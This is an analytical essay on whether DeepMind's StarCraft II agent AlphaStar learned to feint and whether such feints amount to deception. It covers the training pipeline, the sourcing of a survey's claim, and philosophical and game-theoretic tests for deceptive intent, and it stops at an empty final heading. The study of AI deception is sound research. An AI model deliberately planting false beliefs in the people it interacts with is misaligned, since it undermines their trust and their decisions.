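# AlphaStar's feints in StarCraft II and whether they count as deception

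## How AlphaStar was trained and how training could produce a feint

AlphaStar is a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead others, counts AlphaStar among the systems that learned to deceive because it learned to feint. A feint is a visible move towards one target that draws the opponent's forces away from the real one.

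### The game

StarCraft II is a war game, usually played competitively by two players. It runs in real time, so both players give orders continuously throughout a game, which lasts about ten minutes. Each player picks one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a dozen workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research or soldiers. Much of the skill lies in balancing workers, who bring in more resources later, against soldiers, who can defend or attack now. A player loses when they have no buildings left.

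StarCraft players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, a rule known as the fog of war. To find out what the opponent is building or where the opposing army is, a player has to send units to scout, and what they find soon goes out of date. Choi (2020), one of the program's developers, notes in the thesis *AlphaStar* that plans spanning thousands of game steps are often based on a single early observation and an expectation of what the opponent will do next.

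A feint exploits the defender's expectation about where an attack will come. Suppose a defender has two bases and one army, and eight enemy soldiers appear outside the western base while the rest of the enemy army is hidden in the fog. The eight may be the front of the main force or the only soldiers there. The defender will lose the western base if its army stays put and the attack is real, but if the army marches west and the attack is a feint, the main force can enter the eastern base while the defenders are away. The defender can't wait to be certain, because by then the fight will have started. If it could see the whole map, it could simply go and meet the main force.

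### What the network receives and what it puts out

AlphaStar plays each race with a single neural network. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that reached the game's top league. At each step the network receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with their type, owner, health and position; a coarse map of 128 by 128 squares that marks the terrain and the areas currently in sight; and a few figures such as its resources and the time elapsed. Enemy units hidden by the fog of war do not appear in the list, just as a human player cannot see them. A memory component carries information forward from earlier steps, so an order can depend on something a scout saw minutes before.

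The network outputs a probability for each possible order, and the agent draws its next order at random according to these probabilities. An order consists of a type of action (move, attack, build and so on), the units that carry it out, a target, and the time to wait before the next observation. There are about 10^26 possible orders at each step. In the paper's notation, the network is a policy π(a | s, z), where a is the order, s is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the game, and z is a summary of a strategy from a human game.

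At this level a feint is just a series of orders that send eight units to one place and forty to another. No field in the output marks an order as a decoy. The inputs that Vinyals and colleagues list include which parts of the map the network can see, but not what the opponent can see. If the network accounts for the opponent's view at all, it has to infer that view from positions on the map.

### Learning from human games

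DeepMind began with imitation learning, training a network to predict what humans did in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. At each moment of a game, the network received the player's observations and assigned probabilities to possible next orders. Training raised the probability it gave to the order the human chose. The network also received z, a summary that records the first twenty buildings and units the player made and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared in the game. DeepMind then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The resulting program played better than 84% of ranked human players before any reinforcement learning.

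### The league

The remaining improvement came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. An agent that trains only against itself tends to cycle through the same strategies, because it loses the ability to beat those it has stopped using. StarCraft makes this likely because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. To address this, DeepMind trained its agents in a league, a pool of current and past agents that play one another. Twelve agents trained in parallel for 44 days, and DeepMind added frozen copies of them to the pool at intervals until it held almost 900 players.

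Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race, and these later played against the public. A main agent played about a third of its games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league, with harder opponents chosen more often. By default, its chance of meeting a past opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the probability that the agent beats that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favors harder opponents. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

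The other nine agents were exploiters. Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters trained against all past players to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), compares exploiters to a friend who practises with a player to expose their flaws and cares little about beating everyone else. DeepMind reset a main exploiter to the human-imitating network each time a copy of it entered the league, and did the same to league exploiters one time in four, so human-like play kept returning to the pool.

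Agents received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for destroying units or taking ground along the way. Vinyals and colleagues added two methods to keep the agents close to human strategies. In some games, a main agent received a summary z from a human replay and earned auxiliary "pseudo-rewards" for building what the human had built, in a similar order. Throughout training, the agents also paid a penalty when their probabilities for orders moved away from those of the human-imitating network. The pseudo-rewards depended on what an agent built, not where it sent its troops, so they cannot have rewarded a feint directly. The penalty applied to the orders themselves, including those that moved troops.

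The reward did not depend on the opponent's beliefs, so fooling an opponent helped an agent only if the game then ended better for it. Training did use the opponent's observations, along with the agent's own, in the value function. This function estimates from the current position how the game will end, and the estimate is used in training to judge whether a move was better or worse than expected. In a test against fixed opponents, agents won 82% of their games when the value function included the opponent's observations and 22% when it did not.

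This could matter for feints. A value function with access to both sides can detect that the defending army has gone the wrong way while the attacker still sees only fog. Training can then credit the decoy immediately instead of waiting for the end of the game. However, a record of what the opponent's units saw doesn't show how the opponent interpreted it, and the value function was not used in the games against humans.

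### The versions of December 2018 and autumn 2019

The training described so far is that of autumn 2019. DeepMind had already shown the public an earlier AlphaStar, which played under easier conditions.

| | December 2018 | Autumn 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View | Everything in sight, anywhere on the map | Through a camera, as for human players |
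| Actions | Looser limits | At most 22 in five seconds |
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
| Result | 10–0 against two professionals, then one live loss | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), the post that introduced the earlier version, reports five wins against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and five against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his professional race. This version did not use a camera, but GamesBeat made clear at the time that it could not see through the fog of war. MaNa then won a live exhibition game against a prototype that did use a camera and had trained for only seven days. The league at that time also gave individual agents their own goals, such as beating a particular rival or building more of a certain unit, so the account of rewards above does not fully apply to it.

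The autumn version played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Its final ratings, from 30 games with each race, were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three are in Grandmaster, the highest league, and together they put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

The camera is the most important difference for feints. Units outside its view show up with little more than their owner and position, so a distraction can draw away an opponent's attention as well as its army. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, said the autumn version sometimes missed things when TLO was doing several things at once. Its opponents in the league played under the same restriction, so there was more for a distraction to exploit than in 2018.

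### Two routes to a feint

AlphaStar has no hand-written rule for feinting. If it feints, it learned to do so in training, either by imitating human players or by playing in the league.

The imitation route is plausible because strong players routinely divert each other's armies. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa told DeepMind about relying heavily on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. *Is AlphaStar what intuition without reason looks like?* (2019), a blog essay, describes how MaNa diverted its army in the live game by flying in a couple of units to harass AlphaStar's production buildings. AlphaStar turned its whole army round to deal with them, and resumed its advance when MaNa lifted them out. This happened four times, and MaNa used the time to build the force that won. The raids threatened real damage, so they were not pure feints, but they drew the army away as a feint would.

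Feints almost certainly occur in the 971,000 replays, and a network that predicts human orders well will reproduce some of them. In that case, the network has learned only that in certain positions, good players send a small group to one place and the army to another. The human players meant to mislead their opponents, but the network can repeat the pattern whether or not it affects the current opponent. A feint that was merely copied would probably fail now and then, for instance when no enemy unit is in a position to see the decoy.

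In league training, a feint has to help the agent win. An agent might happen to send a few soldiers towards one base and its main force towards another. The opponent's units see the few soldiers, the opponent's army goes to meet them, and the main attack gets through. The agent wins, and the update makes those orders more likely in similar positions. Here "learned" means something stronger, that the agent feints because feints have worked on opponents who reacted to what they saw. Against opponents who never react, a decoy only wastes soldiers, and training would eliminate it. For training to reinforce a feint, the move only has to be linked to winning. The network doesn't have to represent what the opponent believes, though it might.

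The league route therefore depends on opponents that watch and respond, and some evidence suggests that AlphaStar's agents did this badly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively in the games DeepMind released. They also retrained AlphaStar's design on a smaller scale, once unchanged and once with a component that predicts the opponent's hidden forces and a reward for useful scouting. The additions raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against one specialised opponent and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three others. An agent that pays little attention to its opponent's plans is hard to mislead about them. But an agent doesn't need to scout to notice a decoy that walks up to its base, because the decoy is in view of the buildings there. The prototype that lost to MaNa did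 react to visible threats of this kind, if anything too much.

It is less clear how the league would discover a feint in the first place. Choi points out that some StarCraft strategies do worse than nothing if any component is missing, so an agent must find all the components together. A feint seems to be one of these strategies, since a decoy without a well-timed attack elsewhere just loses troops. Random trial and error seldom finds such strategies. In a reduced experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, while the agent with all the human data reached 1,540. The league is therefore unlikely to have invented a feint without any human data. But it did change how the agents played, and DeepMind quotes the professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer calling the result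 "unimaginably unusual".

Most probably both routes contributed, and the penalty for departing from human play makes their shares hard to separate. A simplified case with a single decision shows why. If an agent maximises its expected result minus a penalty of weight λ on its distance from the human-imitating policy (measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are), then its best policy is

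π(a) ∝ π_human(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the expected result of order a. How often the agent feints is thus the human rate multiplied by a factor for success. Say that it feints in 20% of positions of a certain kind. If the human-imitating network does so in 20% as well, the league added nothing. If that network does so in 2%, the league raised the odds about twelvefold. The finished agent's games look the same either way.

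Telling the cases apart would require comparing the finished agent with the human-imitating network in similar positions. DeepMind entered both on Battle.net and released the replays, so the data for this comparison exist. A higher rate of feints in the finished agent would be good evidence that the league reinforced the move, but it would not show that the league invented it. Human play would also have contributed to the reinforcement, because the league's agents all started as imitations of human players and copied their habit of rushing back to defend a base under threat.

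## What the record shows about AlphaStar's feints

### The source of the claim

Park and colleagues describe AlphaStar's feints in two ways in *AI Deception*. In the summary, they write that AlphaStar pretends to move its troops in one direction "while secretly planning an alternative attack". In the main text, they write that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" that it has learned to send forces to an area as a distraction, even when it has no intention of attacking there. Supporting the summary's version requires evidence of a second attack elsewhere on the map, while a decoy alone would support the main text's version.

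Both passages cite a single source for the feints, a January 2019 Vox article by the journalist Kelsey Piper. The day after DeepMind broadcast the matches, the blogger pbokelly (2019) copied the article's opening paragraphs into a post, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*. Those paragraphs describe the game's difficulty and AlphaStar's near-perfect score but don't mention feints. Park and colleagues attribute the feints to the article without quoting it or identifying a game or moment in which one happened. For CICERO, Meta's program for the board game *Diplomacy*, they went through the game transcripts themselves and printed messages in which CICERO misled other players, so a reader can check the claim.

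If Piper was describing play against TLO and MaNa, the feint is in one of the eleven games AlphaStar had played against them by the article's date, and someone who knows StarCraft could look through them in a day. If Piper was repeating what DeepMind had said about games inside the league, the claim is much harder to check.

DeepMind does not mention feints in its two 2019 blog posts or in the *Nature* paper by Vinyals and colleagues. The closest case is a strategy described in the January post, in which league agents sacrificed two Oracles (flying units that are good at killing workers) to disrupt the opponent's economy. This does direct damage, so it can work even if the opposing army never moves. In the same post, DeepMind wrote that early agents liked quick rushes with Photon Cannons (gun turrets) or Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). Such rushes depend on the opponent noticing too late,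 and league agents abandoned them as training went on, evidently because training stopped rewarding them.

### The 99.8% figure

Park and colleagues add that these deceptive capabilities "helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players". That figure comes from AlphaStar's rating. The final agents played only 90 games, so they could have faced at most 90 of the roughly 90,000 ranked players. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games (68%) against high-ranking players.

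A 68% win rate is compatible with such a high rating because Battle.net pairs players of similar strength. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the final ratings with a formula in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between two players:

P(win) ≈ Φ((r − r_i)/568),

where r is the agent's rating, r_i is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, the Protoss agent, at 6,275, should beat a player rated 6,000 about 69% of the time and a player rated 3,500 practically always. Most of the 99.8% are players whom AlphaStar would presumably beat but never faced. The misreading is older than the survey: Wells, in *DeepMind, A.I. firm behind AlphaGo, has just conquered another classic game*, had already written in 2019 that AlphaStar beat 99.8% of the opponents it faced.

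A bigger problem is that Piper's article appeared nine months before DeepMind published the rating, and it concerned the earlier version of AlphaStar. DeepMind explained in October that the new league started only from networks that had imitated human games, not from agents left over from past experiments. A feint in the early matches would therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not that the Grandmaster version feinted too.

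To show that feints "helped", one would also need evidence that AlphaStar would have done worse without them. Vinyals and colleagues ran many experiments in which they removed or changed one component, such as the exploiters, the human data, the camera or the limit on actions, but none removed a tactic. Such an experiment would be hard to design, because an agent that cannot send small groups away from its army cannot scout or raid either. Comparing games with and without feints would also be misleading, since a player who is already ahead risks less by sending a decoy. The margin of error on 61 wins in 90 games is about ten percentage points either way, so a modest benefit might not show in the results.

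### Unit control and surprise

Many people who watched the early matches thought AlphaStar won instead because it controlled its soldiers faster and more precisely than a human can. The best example is the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar had a large army of Stalkers, soldiers that can teleport a short distance, and MaNa had built Immortals, which normally beat them. According to Vice's *DeepMind’s ‘StarCraft’ Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive*, AlphaStar split the Stalkers into squads, attacked from several sides and teleported damaged Stalkers to safety on three fronts at once. MaNa protested that no human opponent would control Stalkers that well. The commentator Kevin "RotterdaM" van der Kooi, a strong Protoss player, called it "not human".

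Every squad in this sort of play was there to fight, so none was a decoy. A spectator might still take the attack for a feint, because enemy soldiers appear in several places and the defender cannot respond to them all.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used the replays to measure how fast AlphaStar played. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached a rate of 495 to MaNa's 615. These figures make the game look fairer than it was, because AlphaStar's bursts came in battle, while MaNa's came early in the game and consisted mostly of flicking between the workers and the main building, to little effect. In 15 replays of professional matches, Korzekwa found that human players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and could not confidently point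 to anyone above 450. AlphaStar needed a burst of almost 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warned that the question is harder to settle than many critics thought. In January, DeepMind instead credited better strategic decisions, citing AlphaStar's low average speed, its reaction delay of about a third of a second, and internal tests in which a version with a camera was nearly as strong. But a player with a low average speed can still act very quickly in bursts, and DeepMind later added a note to its post that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than those of both professionals. Korzekwa's conclusion is better supported for the early matches.

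Unfamiliarity may also have helped AlphaStar. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* included a question from the researcher Vanessa Volz about whether AlphaStar had out-thought the professionals or merely "out-surprised" them. TLO and MaNa faced eleven different agents over the eleven games, so they had no chance to learn an opponent's habits. A player in that position can easily misjudge where an attack is coming from, even without a decoy.

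The speed explanation is weaker for the autumn version. Korzekwa looked at replays shared by players who believed they had met AlphaStar on Battle.net, and in those its speed peaked at 380 actions per minute, outside combat. AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster under the tighter limits, so its other skills must have been good. Those skills could include feints, but also running an economy or choosing when to fight, the last of which TLO singled out for praise.

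### A diversion that worked on AlphaStar

In the clearest diversion in AlphaStar's public games, MaNa's repeated flying raids kept drawing AlphaStar's army home during the live game of January 2019. A columnist in The Escapist listed four things a human player could have done instead, none of which AlphaStar tried: leave a few soldiers at home, build fixed defences, build one or two flying units to hunt the raiders, or ignore them and destroy MaNa's base. Even the last option would have worked, because the raiders were no serious threat.

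Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The prototype may have struggled with its new camera, it may have had too little training, or AlphaStar may always have had this weakness and MaNa only found it in this game. Korzekwa leans towards the first two, partly because the prototype seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces. A player who keeps the whole army together cannot feint, so the live game is the least likely of the eleven to contain a feint by AlphaStar.

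There is also some evidence for a lasting weakness. Korzekwa had the impression from the Battle.net games that the later agents had not learned to defend against such raids either. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) describes a game in which AlphaStar built no anti-aircraft defences before an Oracle raid and suffered badly for it. The paper presents a rival agent built on a language model, so the researchers had a reason to pick an unflattering game, though they also granted that AlphaStar had the better unit control.

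An agent that is easy to mislead can still mislead others, but MaNa's success with the diversion counts a little against the idea that feinting was a regular part of play in the early league. Agents in a league learn by playing one another. If diversions had been common and effective there, agents that brought their whole army home each time would have kept losing until training corrected the habit. MaNa's success suggests that the prototype had seldom met this kind of diversion or had not trained long enough to learn how to respond.

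### How the claim grew

According to a November 2025 survey of AI deception, AlphaStar manipulated the fog of war to show false troop positions, which is a stronger claim than Park and colleagues make. No StarCraft player can do this, because the fog depends on where the opponent's own units and buildings are. In a feint, the decoy units are real and are where they appear to be. The opponent is mistaken about the units still hidden in the fog.

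Two features of the game come closer to giving an opponent a false picture. First, when an enemy building drops out of sight, its last known image stays on the map. Terran players can lift many of their buildings off the ground and move them, which leaves the opponent looking at an outdated image. This doesn't work with troops. Second, the Sentry, a Protoss support unit, can use an ability called hallucination to create illusory soldiers that do no damage but look real to an opponent who has no detector nearby.

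Vinyals and colleagues list "hallucination" among the unit attributes that AlphaStar's network could receive. This is not evidence that AlphaStar ever used hallucinations to mislead anyone, and neither the paper nor DeepMind's posts describe it doing so. Only the Protoss agent could have created hallucinations. The 2025 wording is probably a loose paraphrase of the older claim about feints, but it describes a different and more blatant trick.

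### What a count of feints would need to record

Researchers could settle much of this by studying the replays. DeepMind released the eleven early games and all the games AlphaStar played on Battle.net. The evaluations that Vinyals and colleagues report add up to about 360 Battle.net games. Nobody seems to have published a count of the feints in the replays. The researchers who studied AlphaStar's games looked at other things, such as combat speed, scouting or gaps in its defences.

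A StarCraft II replay file lists the commands that both players gave. A compatible version of the game can re-run the match from this list, and a viewer can watch from either player's side. A researcher can therefore determine what the defender could see at any moment during a suspected feint.

| What to record | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| When and where the small group and the main army moved | Soldiers wandering about with no attack elsewhere |
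| Whether the defender could see the small group but not the main army | A decoy that nobody saw |
| Whether the defending army moved towards the small group, and how often it makes such moves anyway | Coincidence |
| How much damage the small group did or threatened | A raid, or a real attack on two fronts |
| Whether the main army set off before the defenders reacted | A change of plan |
| Attempts that failed | A count made up only of successes |

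A change of plan is the hardest of these to tell from a feint. Suppose AlphaStar sends a small group of soldiers to the western base, finds it well defended and attacks the eastern base instead. The defenders are in the wrong place, and the replay looks much like a feint. AlphaStar may have done this often, given TLO's remark that it knew exactly when to engage or disengage. The orders do not reveal a plan, so a researcher would have to go by timing. If the main army was already heading east when the small group came into view in the west, the eastern attack cannot have been a response to the western defenders.

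Classifying the cases would still take some judgement. Korzekwa expected the speed comparison to be easy, but found it surprisingly difficult even to separate combat commands from the rest. At least two people who know the game well should therefore classify each case independently, without knowing which player is AlphaStar. They would have to watch with the players' selections hidden, because the suspected AlphaStar accounts were identifiable by their lack of control groups, the keyboard shortcuts skilled humans use to select their units.

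Whoever counts AlphaStar's feints should also count those of its human opponents. The opponents it faced on Battle.net appear in the same replays and were mostly of similar strength, so they are a ready comparison. A dozen feints by AlphaStar would be unusual if its opponents made two, but not if they also made a dozen.

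## Whether a feint counts as deception

Even if replays showed that AlphaStar feints, whether it deceives its opponents would be a separate question, though some definitions of a feint include an intent to deceive. The economics paper *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) defines feints as offensive actions that have "the purpose of deceiving rivals" about where or when the main attack will come. Under that definition, calling one of AlphaStar's moves a feint assumes that AlphaStar meant to deceive.

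In *Feint Behaviors and Strategies* (2024), Liu and Peng describe a feint by its form, as a half-finished attack. They model feints for agents in simulated games such as boxing. A punch consists of reaching out, hitting and drawing back, and they build a fake punch from parts of the reaching out and the drawing back. They follow every feint with a real attack, because a feint alone earns no reward, and in training they give much more weight to rewards during the attack than to rewards during the feint.

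Suppose AlphaStar sends eight soldiers towards the opponent's northern base as a feint while forty go south, hidden by the fog of war. An attack that a player calls off halfway can look the same, so how the units move isn't enough to make the feint deceptive.

### The survey's definition

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues call behavior deceptive if it systematically gives others false beliefs "as a means to accomplish some outcome" other than telling the truth. The condition about truth is easily met in a war game, since no player is trying to inform the other. AlphaStar's feint therefore counts as deception if opponents regularly come to believe that the main attack is in the north, and if that false belief helps explain why AlphaStar sends the eight soldiers. The feint would qualify if training reinforced it because opponents kept falling for it, but not if it were a single lucky diversion.

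It is harder to say whether a feint counts as deception if the network merely copied it from human games. Park and colleagues count imitation as an outcome other than truth, and their examples include language models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text. By that standard, a copied feint probably counts as deception. But this stretches the phrase "as a means", because the network would make the move whether or not anyone had ever fallen for it.

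In an appendix to the survey, Park and colleagues answer the objection that a program cannot deceive because it has no beliefs or intentions. They say their definition requires neither, only that the false beliefs it causes be systematically related to an outcome that its training or functioning promotes. They add that AI systems may have beliefs and goals. According to functionalism, the dominant view in the philosophy of mind, a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. On one version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. AlphaStar plausibly wants to win in this sense. Other functionalists also require internal representations that can be true or false, and behavior alone cannot show that AlphaStar has any of what its opponent thinks.

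To manage risk, Park and colleagues suggest asking whether people would call the behavior deceptive in a human. People would call a feint deceptive because they assume that a human who sends eight soldiers north and forty south means to mislead. If the player explained that the northern attack had been real until it met too many defenders, they would no longer call it deceptive, even though the troops had moved in the same way. The comparison with humans therefore still depends on intention.

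### The traditional definition

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, under which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving does not require words. In an example Mahon takes from Kant, someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. Sending eight soldiers towards a base can deceive in the same way. But the attempt has to succeed, because "deceive", unlike "lie", implies that the other person ends up with the false belief. If the defender ignores the soldiers, AlphaStar has at most tried to deceive.

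AlphaStar would thus have to believe that the main attack is in the south and intend its opponent to believe otherwise. The belief is easier to attribute to it, since it is sending forty soldiers south. The intention is more doubtful, because the network might have learned only that this arrangement of troops tends to win, with nothing in it that represents the opponent's false belief.

Philosophers have proposed several changes to the definition. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe the false claim, a condition that a program without beliefs meets, but he still requires intention. Mahon would add that the deceiver must bring about evidence for the false belief. That requirement would distinguish the feint, in which the eight soldiers are the evidence, from keeping an army in the fog, which only leaves the opponent ignorant.

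Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan give the broadest definition of deception, which covers causing or allowing another person to have a false belief or lack a true one, intentionally or not. AlphaStar easily meets this definition, but so does every StarCraft player whose army is out of sight, so saying that AlphaStar learned to deceive would hardly distinguish it from any other program that plays the game. Many philosophers use "mislead" for cases that may be unintentional. In that sense, an observer can say that AlphaStar misled its opponent with a successful feint without taking a position on whether it intended to.

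### Would it send the troops if nobody could see them?

Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors proposed a definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) that keeps intention but makes it something researchers can test from the outside. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it, an agent deceives another about a claim if three things hold:

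1. The agent intentionally causes the other's decision.
2. The other believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The agent does not believe the claim.

Starace and colleagues read "believes" as "acts as though it were true". The defender marches north as though the main attack were coming there, while AlphaStar sends forty soldiers south, as though it were not. This accounts for what each side believes, but not for whether AlphaStar intended to mislead the defender.

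*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in this approach. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The same test applies to the feint. If AlphaStar would keep its eight soldiers for the southern attack when the defending army was certain to march north anyway, then it sent them north to move the defender.

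The definition suggests a simpler test, which is whether AlphaStar would still send the eight soldiers if the opponent could not see them. A raid on the opponent's workers usually works better unseen, but a decoy has no use unless the opponent sees it. If AlphaStar would send the soldiers either way, it is raiding, scouting or repeating a habit, and the opponent's resulting belief is a side effect.

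Ward and colleagues stress that intention depends on how the agent takes the world to be, so the test has to change something AlphaStar can notice. AlphaStar's inputs do not include what its opponent can see. If researchers secretly made the soldiers invisible to the opponent, the network would receive the same observations and give the same orders, whatever its reason for them. Researchers could, for instance, compare positions in which AlphaStar has spotted an enemy scout on the northern path with otherwise identical positions in which it has found the path empty. Because the network gives a probability for each order, they could see how much the scout matters. They would need the network for this, since a replay shows only what AlphaStar did in the position it actually faced.

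Ward and colleagues apply the same method to an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin, though it had seemed to. An agent trained with coins in many places did go for the coin. An agent that had copied a feint could fail in the same way, by feinting where no opponent can see it.

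Passing the test would be good evidence of intention but would not prove it. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioral test matches what an agent really intends if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behavior only to gain by it. MaNa's repeated raids showed that AlphaStar does not always adapt optimally. The test can also mislead. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added remark probably made the request look dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Likewise, an empty path might change AlphaStar's orders because it suggests a weakly defended base. A network that imitates humans well could also pass without having learned anything from the league, because humans send decoys mainly where they are visible.

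### A defender who expects feints

Apart from Chisholm and Feehan's, all these definitions require a false belief, and it is less obvious than it seems that a feint produces one. A small game makes the difficulty clear. The attacker always shows some troops in the north and then strikes in the north or in the south. The defender sees the troops and can cover only one side. The attacker's chances of winning are:

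| | Defender covers north | Defender covers south |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes north | 40% | 90% |
| Attacker strikes south (a feint) | 85% | 10% |

An attacker who never feints wins 40% of the time against a defender who knows it. One who always feints wins 85% of the time against a defender who trusts what they see, but only 10% against one who expects the feint. The best plan against a clever opponent is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the attacker strikes north with probability p and otherwise feints there, their chance of winning is 0.85 − 0.45p when the defender covers north and 0.10 + 0.80p when the defender covers south. These are equal at p = 0.6, so the attacker should strike north 60% of the time and feint 40% of the time, which wins 58% of games whatever the defender does. By the same reasoning, the defender should cover north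 64% of the time.

A defender who knows this mix learns nothing from seeing the troops, because they appear in the north every time. If fog hid them completely, the defender would play the same way and the attacker would still win 58%. The improvement from 40% to 58% comes from being unpredictable. Only a defender who assumes the attack will come where the troops appear is systematically wrong, and the 60–40 mix doesn't exploit that mistake, since it wins 58% against that defender too. To exploit it, the attacker has to feint more than 40% of the time and risk meeting a defender who expects the feint.

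Game theorists have known a general version of this result since the 1980s. If one player's gain is the other's loss and messages don't directly affect the payoffs, then messages between fully rational players carry no information. That makes successful military deception hard to explain. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army group under General Patton, with inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft, to suggest that the invasion would come at Calais. Hendricks and McAfee recount that the German command took the landings for the diversion, and that nineteen divisions stayed at Calais after the landings began.

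Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from this example but allows that some players may not be fully rational, which can make lying advantageous. In some versions of the model, the rational players exploit the others and are never fooled themselves. In others, as Hendricks and McAfee point out, one fully rational player sometimes fools another.

One could also reply to the argument from the small game that each successful feint still leaves someone wrong. Under the best mix, the attack comes in the south while the defender is covering north in about 26% of games (0.40 × 0.64). But a defender who knows the mix correctly believes that there is a 60% chance of a northern attack. Covering north was a reasonable bet that lost. Even if covering north amounts to believing in a northern attack, as Starace and colleagues' reading of belief allows, the troops did not cause the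 mistake, because this defender would have covered north just as often without seeing them.

The reply is more convincing when decoys use up resources, as they do in StarCraft. In Hendricks and McAfee's model, the attacker divides a fixed amount of resources between two places, and the defender gets an unreliable signal of which place is receiving more. If the defender ignored the signal, the attacker would stop wasting resources on decoys. The signal would then be a guide to the real attack, and the defender would be foolish to ignore it. So a rational defender favours the place where the troops seem to be, and feints sometimes work.

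Suppose attacks are equally likely on either side, and three out of four come where the troops appear. A defender who sees troops in the north should raise the probability of a northern attack from 50% to 75%. One time in four, the troops are a feint and this moves the defender's estimate the wrong way. The defender should still watch the troops, because doing so makes the defender right 75% of the time instead of 50%. Each successful feint therefore misleads even a rational defender, although seeing troops is informative on average. A definition of deception that excluded these cases merely because the defender was never certain would be too strict.

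In the model, the best size for a decoy also depends on how easily the defender can tell which place is getting more resources. If it is easy to tell, small feints are useless, and an attacker who feints puts more than half of their resources into the feint. If the defender's information is poor, the attacker always feints a little and keeps most resources for the real attack. Eight soldiers out of 48 is a small feint, so it would be worthwhile only if the fog kept the defender from judging how the army was divided.

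### Deception over several rounds

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, distinguish deception from unpredictability. They call play non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mixed strategy that everyone knows. Deception, in their model, exploits opponents who predict a player's next move from how often the player has made each move before. Their example is the pool shark, who loses on purpose until someone is willing to play for money. The "deception bonus" is how much more the best deceptive sequence of moves earns than the best fixed, known mixed strategy.

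The bonus can be large in the feint game. A defender might count past attacks and cover north whenever more than 60% of them came there, and south otherwise. An attacker who knows this rule can strike the uncovered side every time. This means attacking south whenever the northern share is above 60% and north otherwise, so the share settles at 60% in the long run. The attacker wins 90% of the northern attacks and 85% of the southern ones, or 88% overall, which is 30 percentage points more than the honest mix. The attacker feints exactly as often as in the honest mix, so the difference would show in the order of the feints but not in their number.

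AlphaStar fits neither description neatly. It picks its orders at random, using probabilities set by a fixed network, but its opponents did not know those probabilities. It played anonymously on Battle.net, so they had no record of its earlier games to learn from. Its memory would allow it to make two real attacks within a game and then feint the third time. Researchers could check the replays to see whether its feints tend to follow real attacks on the same side.

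Opponents who knew nothing about AlphaStar presumably judged its moves by what human players do. If it feinted about as often as humans do in similar positions, those expectations were roughly right, and its feints misled opponents no more than a human's would. If it feinted much more often, opponents would have trusted its troop movements too much. Whether AlphaStar systematically deceived them therefore depends partly on how often it feinted compared with human players.

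### Whether it is wrong

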